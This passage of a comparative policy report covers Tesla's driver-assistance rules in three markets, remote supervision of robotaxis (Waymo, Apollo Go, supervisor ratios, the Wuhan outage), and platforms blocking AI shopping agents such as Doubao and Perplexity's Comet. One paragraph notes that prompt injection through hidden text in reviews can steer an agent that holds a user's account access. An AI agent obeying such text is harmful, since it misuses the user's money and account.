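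ETSC's June 2026 letter mentions two further federal investigations, one into cars that ran red lights with the system on and the other into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras had poor visibility. The letter also cites a March 2026 NTSB finding that linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes. The NTSB concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

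No federal rule sets how quickly a car must warn inattentive drivers, so Tesla decides how closely its system monitors American drivers. In December 2025 Musk said that the latest version of the system would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most states prohibit texting while driving. A carmaker that allowed this in Europe would breach Regulation 171.

A California law that took effect in 2023 forbids carmakers to name or advertise a partially automated driving system in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the department dropped the threat in February 2026. Tesla could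 keep the name "Full Self-Driving" because it had added the word "Supervised" to it in 2024.

### What explains the differences

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the road | Tesla certifies the car itself; NHTSA checks later | Dutch approval, national recognitions, vote due on 15 December 2026 | Permission in advance; partial rollout from 4 December 2026 |
| Monitoring | Tesla sets it | Eyes on the road, hands free to take over; temporary lockout | Constant supervision; the new standard adds hands-on rules from 2027 |
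| Manoeuvres | City and motorway driving | City and motorway driving, where the country allows it | City and motorway driving, except toll stations |
| Speeding | Modes that exceed the limit | Up to 10% over the limit | The 2025 draft forbids a default margin |
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Price | Subscription, $99 a month in early 2026 | Varies by country | 64,000 yuan, about $9,500 |

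Regulation explains the name, the speed settings and much of the timing. In Europe, Tesla renamed the system, reduced the speed offset and monitored drivers more closely within a few months. These changes are especially good evidence because particular governments had asked for them and Tesla needed those governments' votes at the time. Regulators in China, Europe and California also objected to Tesla's marketing for the same reason, that it could make drivers overestimate the system, an agreement one would not expect from Bradford's three models.

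Regulation explains Tesla's long wait in China less well. While Tesla waited, BYD and Huawei-backed brands extended their city-driving functions to more models. In the first part of 2026, about 70% of new Chinese passenger cars had a Level 2 system, and more than 30% could follow a navigation route. Chinese law allowed systems like the one Tesla wanted to sell, so the delay was probably due to something specific to Tesla.

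Data rules are one likely reason. Musk said in early 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving videos abroad to train its software, and that the American government would not let Tesla train it in China. The company had to use publicly available videos of Chinese streets instead. Neither restriction limits Chinese carmakers as much. Trade policy may also have mattered, since press reports that year suggested that Beijing was withholding approval to gain leverage in its talks with Washington. The authorities have never confirmed this, and the timing of an approval is rarely enough to show whether such reports are true.

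Access to the system can vary within a country because it depends on the car's hardware. If two drivers in Shanghai bought the same model in different years, the same law applies to both, but only the one with the newer computer can use the system in the city. A comparison of how much autonomy Chinese and American drivers hand over would need to account for the age of their cars.

Competition affects Tesla's eagerness for approval more than it affects the content of the rules. Tesla's European sales fell by 27% in 2025, and it told regulators that approval was crucial for a recovery. In China it sold 15% fewer cars in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, while the electric car market shrank by less than 5%. Tesla therefore had strong reasons to accept a more modest name and a lower top speed. European governments also have commercial interests. BMW already holds an approval for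 hands-free motorway driving, and a precedent for city streets might benefit German carmakers.

Culture may still affect how people use the system once they have it. Testing this would require comparing drivers who have the same software under the same rules. That is now possible because the recognitions put Dutch, Italian and Lithuanian owners under one approval. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Those reports would be better evidence than a survey if they recorded how often drivers in each country switch the system on, look away or get locked out, and if RDW published them.

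## Driverless taxis and their remote supervisors

Tesla's assistance system leaves a human driver responsible in every market where it is sold. The people who oversee driverless taxis sit in an office, sometimes in another country. These taxis are at Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within set areas and conditions and should come to a safe stop without human help when something goes wrong. Two of the largest operators are Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu.

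### Advising, approving and driving

If a removal van blocks a driverless taxi on a narrow street, a remote worker may help in one of three ways. She may tell the car that the van is unloading and leave the software to find a way round, though the software can disregard this advice. She may approve a manoeuvre that the car has proposed, such as crossing the solid centre line, which the car has to wait for her approval to do. Or she may use live video to steer the car past the van herself, which in effect makes her the driver.

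American companies mostly describe their remote staff as advisers. In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey questioned seven of the companies, and his office reported their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, said its staff cannot drive them remotely. Tesla's staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. Waymo denies that it uses remote driving, but some of its American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report published by Interaksyon. Waymo says they have done so only in training.

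Bad advice from a remote worker can still cause harm. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject a suggestion, but the software didn't reject this one.

Remote driving also depends much more on a fast connection than answering questions does. Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Either delay is harmless when staff are answering a question about a parked van, but in 250 milliseconds a car travels about one metre at 10 mph and seven metres at 65 mph.

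### Cars per supervisor as attention and as cost

The number of cars per supervisor limits how much attention each car can get and determines most of the cost of supervision. This is why operators want to raise it and some regulators cap it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. An agent who divided her time equally among 43 cars could give each one 84 seconds an hour, compared with twenty minutes if she had three cars.

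If an agent costs $30 an hour, supervision costs $10 per car per hour when each agent supervises three cars and 70 cents when each supervises 43. Waymo's fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 per car per day, so round-the-clock supervision would add roughly $12.60 to each ride at three cars per agent and 90 cents at 43. A company that had to employ one agent per car would save little by removing the driver.

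The figure of 43 cars per agent counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair, so each agent has fewer cars on the road than that. It also counts only the agents on duty. Keeping 70 posts staffed day and night takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, which would be only ten cars per employee. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and the company has confirmed that it has agents in the Philippines. Markey's office found no other company that uses remote staff overseas. Lower wages are the obvious attraction, so the cost per agent varies even within one firm.

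Judging whether 43 is too many requires knowing how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, provided one of the few public figures in 2023, when it said that its cars needed help every four or five miles and that it had one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars.

Averages also hide the worst moments. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that some took too long to answer. An office staffed for an ordinary evening can be badly short of people when every car meets the same problem.

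### The Chinese limit of three cars

China sets a minimum of one remote supervisor for every three vehicles, but the national version is guidance and is oddly worded. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let taxis use "remote safety officers" in designated areas if the city government approves. The ratio of officers to vehicles may be "no less than 1:3", so each officer can supervise at most three cars.

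This permission covers only "fully autonomous" taxis; "highly autonomous" ones must carry a safety officer. In the Chinese classification, which broadly follows the international levels, "highly autonomous" corresponds to Level 4 and "fully autonomous" to Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, so the guidelines, read literally, would require a safety officer in every robotaxi in China. Apollo Go and its rivals nonetheless carry passengers without one, probably because the guidelines cover vehicles with ordinary product approval, whereas most robotaxis have run under separate testing and demonstration permits issued by cities.

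The most important rules are therefore local. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models to develop it and does not present it as authoritative, summarises dozens of them. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote officer per driverless car by default, but a company can apply to have one officer supervise up to three cars. Jiangmen, a smaller city in Guangdong, starts at one officer for three cars and requires each officer to complete 40 hours of training and 50 hours of remote-control operation.

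Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles took effect on 1 April 2025 and covers infrastructure, road operation, safety and liability. The city controls supervision mainly in stages. Its implementing measures of October 2025 require a company to operate with a safety officer before it moves on to driverless activities. Xinjiang uses test distance, generally requiring 5,000 km of road tests for a vehicle with a remote officer, compared with 1,000 km or 240 hours for one with an officer on board.

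A Chinese remote officer also has a different job from a Waymo agent, who responds to requests from the cars. In a January 2025 drafting note for an industry standard, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences said that the officer watches the vehicle and its surroundings from a console during normal operation. When something abnormal happens, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes control, pulls the car over or works with staff on the ground.

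Even within China, a company's "remote assistant" may not be the same as a regulator's "safety officer". Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, has told investors that one of its remote assistants can look after twenty or more cars. If those assistants were safety officers under the local rules, a limit of three cars each would make this illegal. They may have a separate, less demanding job, or the company may be describing what its technology allows rather than its current practice.

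### Germany, Britain, California and Texas

Germany has the clearest legal definition of the role. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a "technical supervisor" is available, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the car cannot pass an obstacle within its normal rules, it stops safely, proposes an alternative manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor to approve it. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the car has put itself into a safe stop, but does not have to watch continuously. The law does not specify how many cars one supervisor may oversee. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's certificate, which limits how cheaply a company can fill the post.

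The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how the car drives and, for journeys without anyone in charge on board, requires a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. The Act sets no ratio of remote supervisors to vehicles and leaves the details to regulations and licences. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services earlier. Apollo Go began road tests in London with Uber and Freenow at the end of July 2026 and hopes to carry the public in 2027. The company is used to local ratios in China but will probably have to satisfy UK rules that don't set one.

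No US federal standard covers remote assistance. California requires a driverless car to have a communication link through which staff can monitor it and talk to its passengers, but the state has not set how many cars one person may supervise. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on the road and another from the utilities commission to charge for rides. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have permission to test with a driver and six without one, and Waymo is the only company with a deployment permit that is running driverless cars.

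Texas was long among the most permissive states. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit and barred cities from adding their own rules. Since May 2026, commercial operators have needed state authorisation, which is based largely on their own statements that their cars obey traffic law, record data and can stop safely. New York still required cars to have a human driver at the start of 2026.

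| Place or operator | Cars per person | The person's job |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, default | 1 | Watches the car, assists or intervenes |
| Shanghai with approval, Jiangmen, Chinese national guidelines | Up to 3 | Watches the cars and can take control |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Answered requests from the cars |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers requests from the cars |
| Germany | No limit in the law | Releases manoeuvres, deactivates the car |
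| UK | No limit in the Act | Operator must detect and handle problems |
| California and Texas | No limit | Mostly for the company to decide |

The Chinese and Waymo figures in this table measure different things, so they don't show that a Waymo car gets a fourteenth of the oversight of a Chinese one. The Chinese figures are legal limits for people who watch particular cars. The Waymo figure is the company's average for people who wait for calls, and it omits roadside crews and customer service staff.

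The variation within countries is more informative. Shanghai's default is three times as strict as Jiangmen's, and a car that could legally carry passengers without a driver in Austin needed one in New York. The cities in each pair don't differ much in national culture. Local law explains these differences directly. The Chinese cities also loosen their rules as a company gains experience, which fits the explanation based on the stage of adoption.

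### Waymo's freeway ban and the Wuhan outage

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the service returned gradually from 29 July, beginning in Phoenix.

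The problem came back when three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), which also reports an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. (Despite the headline, the order covers only California.) On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the department's stated reason as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

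Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026). No authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas had ordered the pause, but the company presumably runs much the same software there, and a serious crash in Phoenix a week after California's warning would have been hard to defend. Rides on city streets continued. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that freeway tests with trained specialists would go on, so after the ban Waymo's cars would use freeways only with a specialist on board.

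China's best-documented failure happened in Wuhan, Apollo Go's largest fully driverless area. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road. ifeng Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform. It describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until police came. The police said that nobody was hurt and that the initial finding was a system fault.

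Some passengers reached remote staff much faster than others. One, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. Another told reporters that the system cut off his emergency calls and that he dialled customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered. More supervisors might have shortened callers' waits. But if the cloud connection caused the stop, even one supervisor per car could not have used that connection to move the cars. Shanghai's new measures address this situation better than a staffing ratio does, because they require a company to send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes.

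Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that China then stopped issuing new Level 4 licences and that three agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their programmes. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* says the freeze stopped companies from adding cars, starting pilots or entering new cities. Reuters could not confirm the freeze at the time, and the ministries did not comment.

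The freeze lasted about three months. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan* (2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by late July. That month Shenzhen let a newcomer, Momenta, begin robotaxi tests (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). In early August Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre. By October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026).

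California restricted one company on one kind of road, gave its reasons and set a condition for lifting the ban. China's reported freeze also held back companies whose cars had not failed, and by early September Baidu had not published the cause of the outage or what it had changed. Bradford's labels seem to fit only partly. The Chinese state used its power and the company in California paused voluntarily, but a Californian agency imposed the freeway ban and had previously taken away Cruise's driverless permits. Both countries allowed expansion first and restricted it after a visible failure.

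### The UN regulation and China's standard for Levels 3 and 4

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, GTR No. 26. China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work, according to *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The regulation covers the maker's safety management, testing, monitoring of cars on the road, and a "safety case" in which the maker argues with evidence that the system is safe.

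The agreement that governs global technical regulations includes both China and the United States, unlike the agreement behind Regulation 171. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must start its own process for adopting it, but can still decide not to adopt it. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals.

On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Britain's Act uses nearly the same benchmark, "careful and competent human drivers". A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the person in the driver's seat is ready to take over. Reviewers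 examine the maker's safety management and safety file, and independent testers then check the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. China adds test scenarios based on its own traffic and stricter duties to inform users.

The June draft also contained a rule directly relevant to Wuhan. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must choose a reasonable response using its own equipment and may not depend on remote staff. Stopping in a traffic lane would be hard to defend as reasonable if the car could have pulled over. Under such a rule, remote supervisors are a convenience for getting the car moving again, much as Waymo describes its agents, and their absence should not create a danger.

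The rules are converging, but mainly for the vehicle and its maker. Chinese cities still decide which roads are open and how many officers a company needs, and Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) calls Chinese regulation "fragmented" despite the national standard then in preparation. In the United States, the UN text binds carmakers only if the federal government turns it into a rule.

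Chinese rules differ on who is responsible for a traffic violation caused by the software. Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, takes action against the vehicle's owner or manager. A draft revision of the national traffic law, published in August 2026, would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible unless it proved that the automated system was not involved. If the legislature adopts that clause, operators that buy their cars from a carmaker would no longer be responsible for these violations in Jiaxing, while operators that build their own would be responsible throughout China.

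## AI agents and the platforms that block them

While a driverless taxi needs permission from a regulator, an AI agent that shops or books travel needs the cooperation of the companies whose apps and websites it uses. Those companies can refuse to deal with the agent even if the customer wants to use it and the law allows it. Large platforms in China and the United States have done this since late 2025, although neither country has an AI rule that requires it.

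### How an agent works inside another company's app

Some companies offer an official interface, a set of commands that other software can send, such as "find kettles under €50" or "place this order". The company decides which commands exist, which agents may send them and what they cost.

An agent can also use the interface that the company built for people. It takes a screenshot, a model works out where the search box is, and the software taps the box and types. The agent then takes another screenshot to check the result. This is slower and more error-prone, but it works in almost any app without the owner's agreement.

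Platform owners have commercial reasons to object to AI agents. Suppose an online shop earns 8% commission on a €45 kettle, or €3.60, and sellers pay it €0.40 for each click on an advertisement. A person who clicks on four advertisements before buying brings in another €1.60. An agent told to find the cheapest well-reviewed kettle may click on none, which cuts the shop's income from the sale by 31%. The shop also learns less about what the customer considered and rejected, and it may lose the chance to promote its own payment service. If the agent compares several shops each time, the customer has little reason to care which one she buys from.

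Agent makers can have the same problem. The business site Huxiu points out that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, depends on advertising in the video feed of its app Douyin, and that this advertising would lose value if ByteDance's own agent chose products for people. Commission on orders that the agent sends to Douyin's shop might make up for the lost revenue.

In SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Varakantham suggests a possible compromise in which agents could pay for official interfaces and share revenue with the apps.

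### Doubao and the apps that refused it

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. ZTE gave the assistant system-level permissions, so it could read the screen and tap inside other companies' apps. When asked to buy something, it could open several shopping apps, compare prices and place the cheapest order, leaving the final payment to the user.

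Starting the next day, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged out people who used the assistant to operate it and reported an abnormal login environment. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) lists the Agricultural Bank of China's app among the others that reportedly blocked the assistant. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also interrupted users with security prompts. WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls.

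ByteDance backed down within days. It disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December, and two days later it restricted the assistant in financial apps, some games and apps that reward people for activity.

The consumer version followed in September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) notes that ByteDance now offers phone operation only as a beta feature. The assistant uses official interfaces where they exist and otherwise taps the screen. ByteDance also published a protocol that lets developers block the assistant from their whole app or from certain pages and actions. The protocol is opt-out, so after 30 days' notice ByteDance could gradually open any app to the assistant if its developer had not objected.

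Many developers objected. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) breaks down the list of refusals that ByteDance published on 14 October. Tencent and its affiliates had 65 of the 151 apps, Alibaba's group 23, the video company Kuaishou 14 and the delivery company Meituan 11. Together, these four groups accounted for about three quarters of the refusals.

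Eight days later the list had grown to 166, including the ride-hailing company Didi, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). ByteDance now also keeps its agent out of banking, payment and lending apps itself, instead of waiting for each company to refuse. The article attributes this change to the high risks in finance and possibly to regulatory considerations.

Several of the companies that refused Doubao accept other agents. 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026) reports that in June WeChat invited developers to connect their services to its own AI agent, and that Meituan and Didi said they would join. Alibaba's assistant Qwen can already order through Taobao and pay through Alipay. Meituan and Didi also work with a phone from the startup StepFun, whose agent uses only official interfaces. Meituan opened its errand service to that agent, but not food delivery. So these companies object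 to Doubao's method, or to ByteDance having control, more than to agents in general.

State television came closest to an official response. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) describes the conflict as a predictable stage in the technology's development and takes neither side. It compares ByteDance's protocol to robots.txt, the file websites use to specify what search engines may copy, which began as a voluntary proposal and became a general standard. An engineer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences adds that the authorities will need to provide guidance before the protocol can become a standard.

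The government's May policy on agents gives the user the final say over an agent's decisions, but that principle does not require other companies to give the agent access to their platforms. The state could impose such a requirement. In 2021, the industry ministry told Chinese internet companies to stop blocking links to one another's services.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an American AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on the user's behalf. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

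McCarthy (2026) reports in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that on 9 March 2026 a district judge found Amazon likely to succeed under both laws and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's assistant. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals in AI. Amazon called the assistant "a textbook violation" of the law. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla were among the organisations supporting Perplexity.

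On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction, mainly because of how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

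The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using agents. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote saying that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Courts might also treat an agent differently if it logs in to Amazon from its maker's servers, since the customer's computer would not be making the connection.

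Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove a different account of how the assistant connects, the hacking claims might become viable again. The case is back in the district court, and the injunction has not been restored.

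The evening before Amazon filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. So the August ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit but gives no agent a right to enter Amazon's store.

### Security, fraud and what the agent makers answer

Fraudsters also use software that taps through apps. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that Doubao set off the platforms' security controls because it imitated human interactions. A shop that sees thirty perfectly timed taps from a customer's account can't easily tell whether they come from the AI agent on her new phone or from a fraudster who has her password.

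Responsibility for errors is another problem. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) lists likely concerns for each type of app, including private messages on social networks, mistaken orders and refunds in shops, identity checks at banks and cheating in games. The companies did not give their reasons for refusing access to the Doubao phone assistant.

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself as an agent and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them. According to summaries of ByteDance's statements on the technology site DoNews, users must authorize its assistant's sensitive permissions and start its simulated taps, which they can interrupt. The summaries also say that the assistant does not store what is on the screen. Perplexity compares its assistant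 to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout.

These replies apply to an agent that does what its user asked. They don't help much against prompt injection, because an agent tricked by hidden text still has the user's permission and access to her logged-in account. Browser software that fills in an address doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't read product reviews and act on them.

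If agents identified themselves, shops could tell them apart from thieves and set lower spending limits for agents. But a shop could then block every rival's agent with one line of code, which gives agent makers a reason to hide their agents. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to stay away from companies that decline to take part, so its proposal solves the security problem without giving agents access.

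Security also seems to be only part of the motive. Two of the refusals came from DeepSeek and Kimi, chatbots that people do not usually use to move money, and 吕 attributes the refusals by AI apps to competition. Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations in its store, where it also sells more than $60 billion of advertising a year.

Amazon's position is also awkward because its own "Buy for Me" feature has an agent buy products from other companies' websites. In early 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out, the same arrangement ByteDance offers app developers.

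The security argument for blocking agents is strongest for banks. They earn little from advertising to customers inside their apps, and money stolen through a transfer can be impossible to recover.

### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) might help agents gain access to platforms that block them. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that runs an operating system must give other companies free and effective access to the same phone features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may restrict this access to protect the system's integrity, but only through strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which it must justify.

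Equal access could mean that other companies' AI assistants can start when the user says a phrase or holds a button, see what is on the screen and act in other apps, if the phone maker's own assistant can.

The Commission first spelled out this duty for Apple. In March 2025 it adopted two decisions. One covers nine iPhone features used mainly by connected devices such as headphones and watches, and the other covers how Apple must handle requests for access. Apple challenged the decisions in court, arguing that they endanger privacy and innovation.

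On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify Google's duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). One concerns the Android features that Google's assistant Gemini uses. The other concerns Google's search data, including whether AI chatbot makers are entitled to it. The DMA gives the Commission six months for such proceedings, so both decisions were due in late July 2026.

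Article 6(7) covers operating systems and designated virtual assistants, but not shops. Amazon's marketplace is a designated service, but the access duty does not apply to it. An assistant with full access to an Android phone could therefore open Amazon's app, and Amazon could still block it. Article 6(9) lets customers pass their data from a gatekeeper to a company they choose. A customer could use it to give an agent her order history, which would help the agent pick a kettle but would not let it buy one.

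Ordinary competition law can go further. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through its business interface from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 and announced in February that it intended to impose interim measures. In March, Meta offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. Six months later, Amazon blocked Meta's own Muse, and Meta did not complain publicly.

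### One kettle bought in three places

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to choose and order a kettle for about $45 (300 yuan). In China she uses Doubao on a Nubia phone, in the United States Comet on Amazon, and in the EU an independent assistant on an Android phone.

| Step | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent access | The user authorizes it (agent's maker) | The user starts the assistant (agent's maker) | The user grants permissions (phone's operating system) |
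| Search and choose | By hand on Taobao (platform); the agent may do it in apps that have not refused | The agent, unless Amazon blocks it (platform) | The agent, unless the shop blocks it (platform) |
| Place the order | By hand on Taobao (platform) | The agent may do it; its maker decides whether it stops to ask | The buyer must explicitly accept that she has to pay (law) |
| Pay | By hand (agent's maker), with any password or face check that the payment firm wants | Saved card; the card issuer may query a suspicious payment (payment firm) | Two-factor check (law), unless the payment firm uses an exemption |

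European law requires the most confirmation of purchases. EU consumer law makes online shops use an order button that clearly states the obligation to pay. Legislators wrote this rule for people, and it is uncertain whether a buyer has explicitly accepted the obligation when her agent presses the button. The AI Act adds no confirmation requirement for shopping, which it does not treat as high-risk.

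EU payment law generally requires two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to the exact amount and payee. An agent therefore can't use the approval for a €42 kettle to buy a €400 coffee machine. Payment firms may skip the check for payments under €30, payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and payments they assess as low-risk. Whether an agent can pay without the check may therefore depend on the bank's fraud statistics.

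American law leaves more of this to the companies. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, so card issuers have a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. It is less clear who bears the loss when an agent the customer authorized buys the wrong thing.

A buyer may also be able to correct the mistake afterwards. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and Chinese law gives them seven. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so buyers depend on the shop's returns policy. Reviewing a purchase afterwards is therefore easiest in the EU, where the law also requires the most approval beforehand.

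Chinese buyers on Taobao do more by hand than American buyers because Alibaba refuses to let ByteDance's agent operate there, and ByteDance itself bars the agent from using payment apps. No binding Chinese rule on agents requires the manual work. A researcher who counted completed purchases would find little autonomy and might wrongly attribute the low count to state control or cautious consumers.

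### Whether nationality explains the disputes

Amazon and Alibaba operate under different laws and political systems, yet both block rivals' shopping agents while developing their own. Market structure would explain this, because both companies earn money when customers search inside their stores. A purely national explanation would require separate reasons in each country that happen to lead to the same behaviour.

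Nationality also doesn't easily explain differences within each country. On the same Nubia phone, under the same law, Doubao could not operate Taobao in mid-October, while Taobao's competitor JD.com had not refused. In the United States, Etsy and Walmart agreed in autumn 2025 to sell through ChatGPT, shortly before Amazon sued Perplexity. A company with a smaller share of online shopping has more to gain from customers an agent brings. Chinese consumers don't seem especially reluctant to delegate either, given the crowds that wanted OpenClaw on their computers a few months earlier.

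The comparison is limited because these disputes became known through large companies fighting over them, while shops that quietly admit agents don't make the news. Banks in particular might refuse agents for safety reasons in any country, which would support explaining the refusals by sector rather than by country.

National law affects how these disputes end. In the United States, the outcome so far depends on the meaning of "access" in a 1986 statute. The EU can order Google to open Android before a rival has proved any harm in court. In China, the companies have mostly settled the matter among themselves.

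ByteDance retreated quickly, while Perplexity fought Amazon through two courts. The companies' bargaining positions offer a simpler explanation for this difference than a Chinese preference for avoiding open conflict, especially since Tencent and ByteDance have sued each other many times. More than a billion people use WeChat to talk, pay and work, so hardly anyone in China would buy a phone that might log them out of it. But a Comet user whom Amazon blocks can still open another browser and make the purchase herself.

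## Diagnosis and prescribing without a doctor

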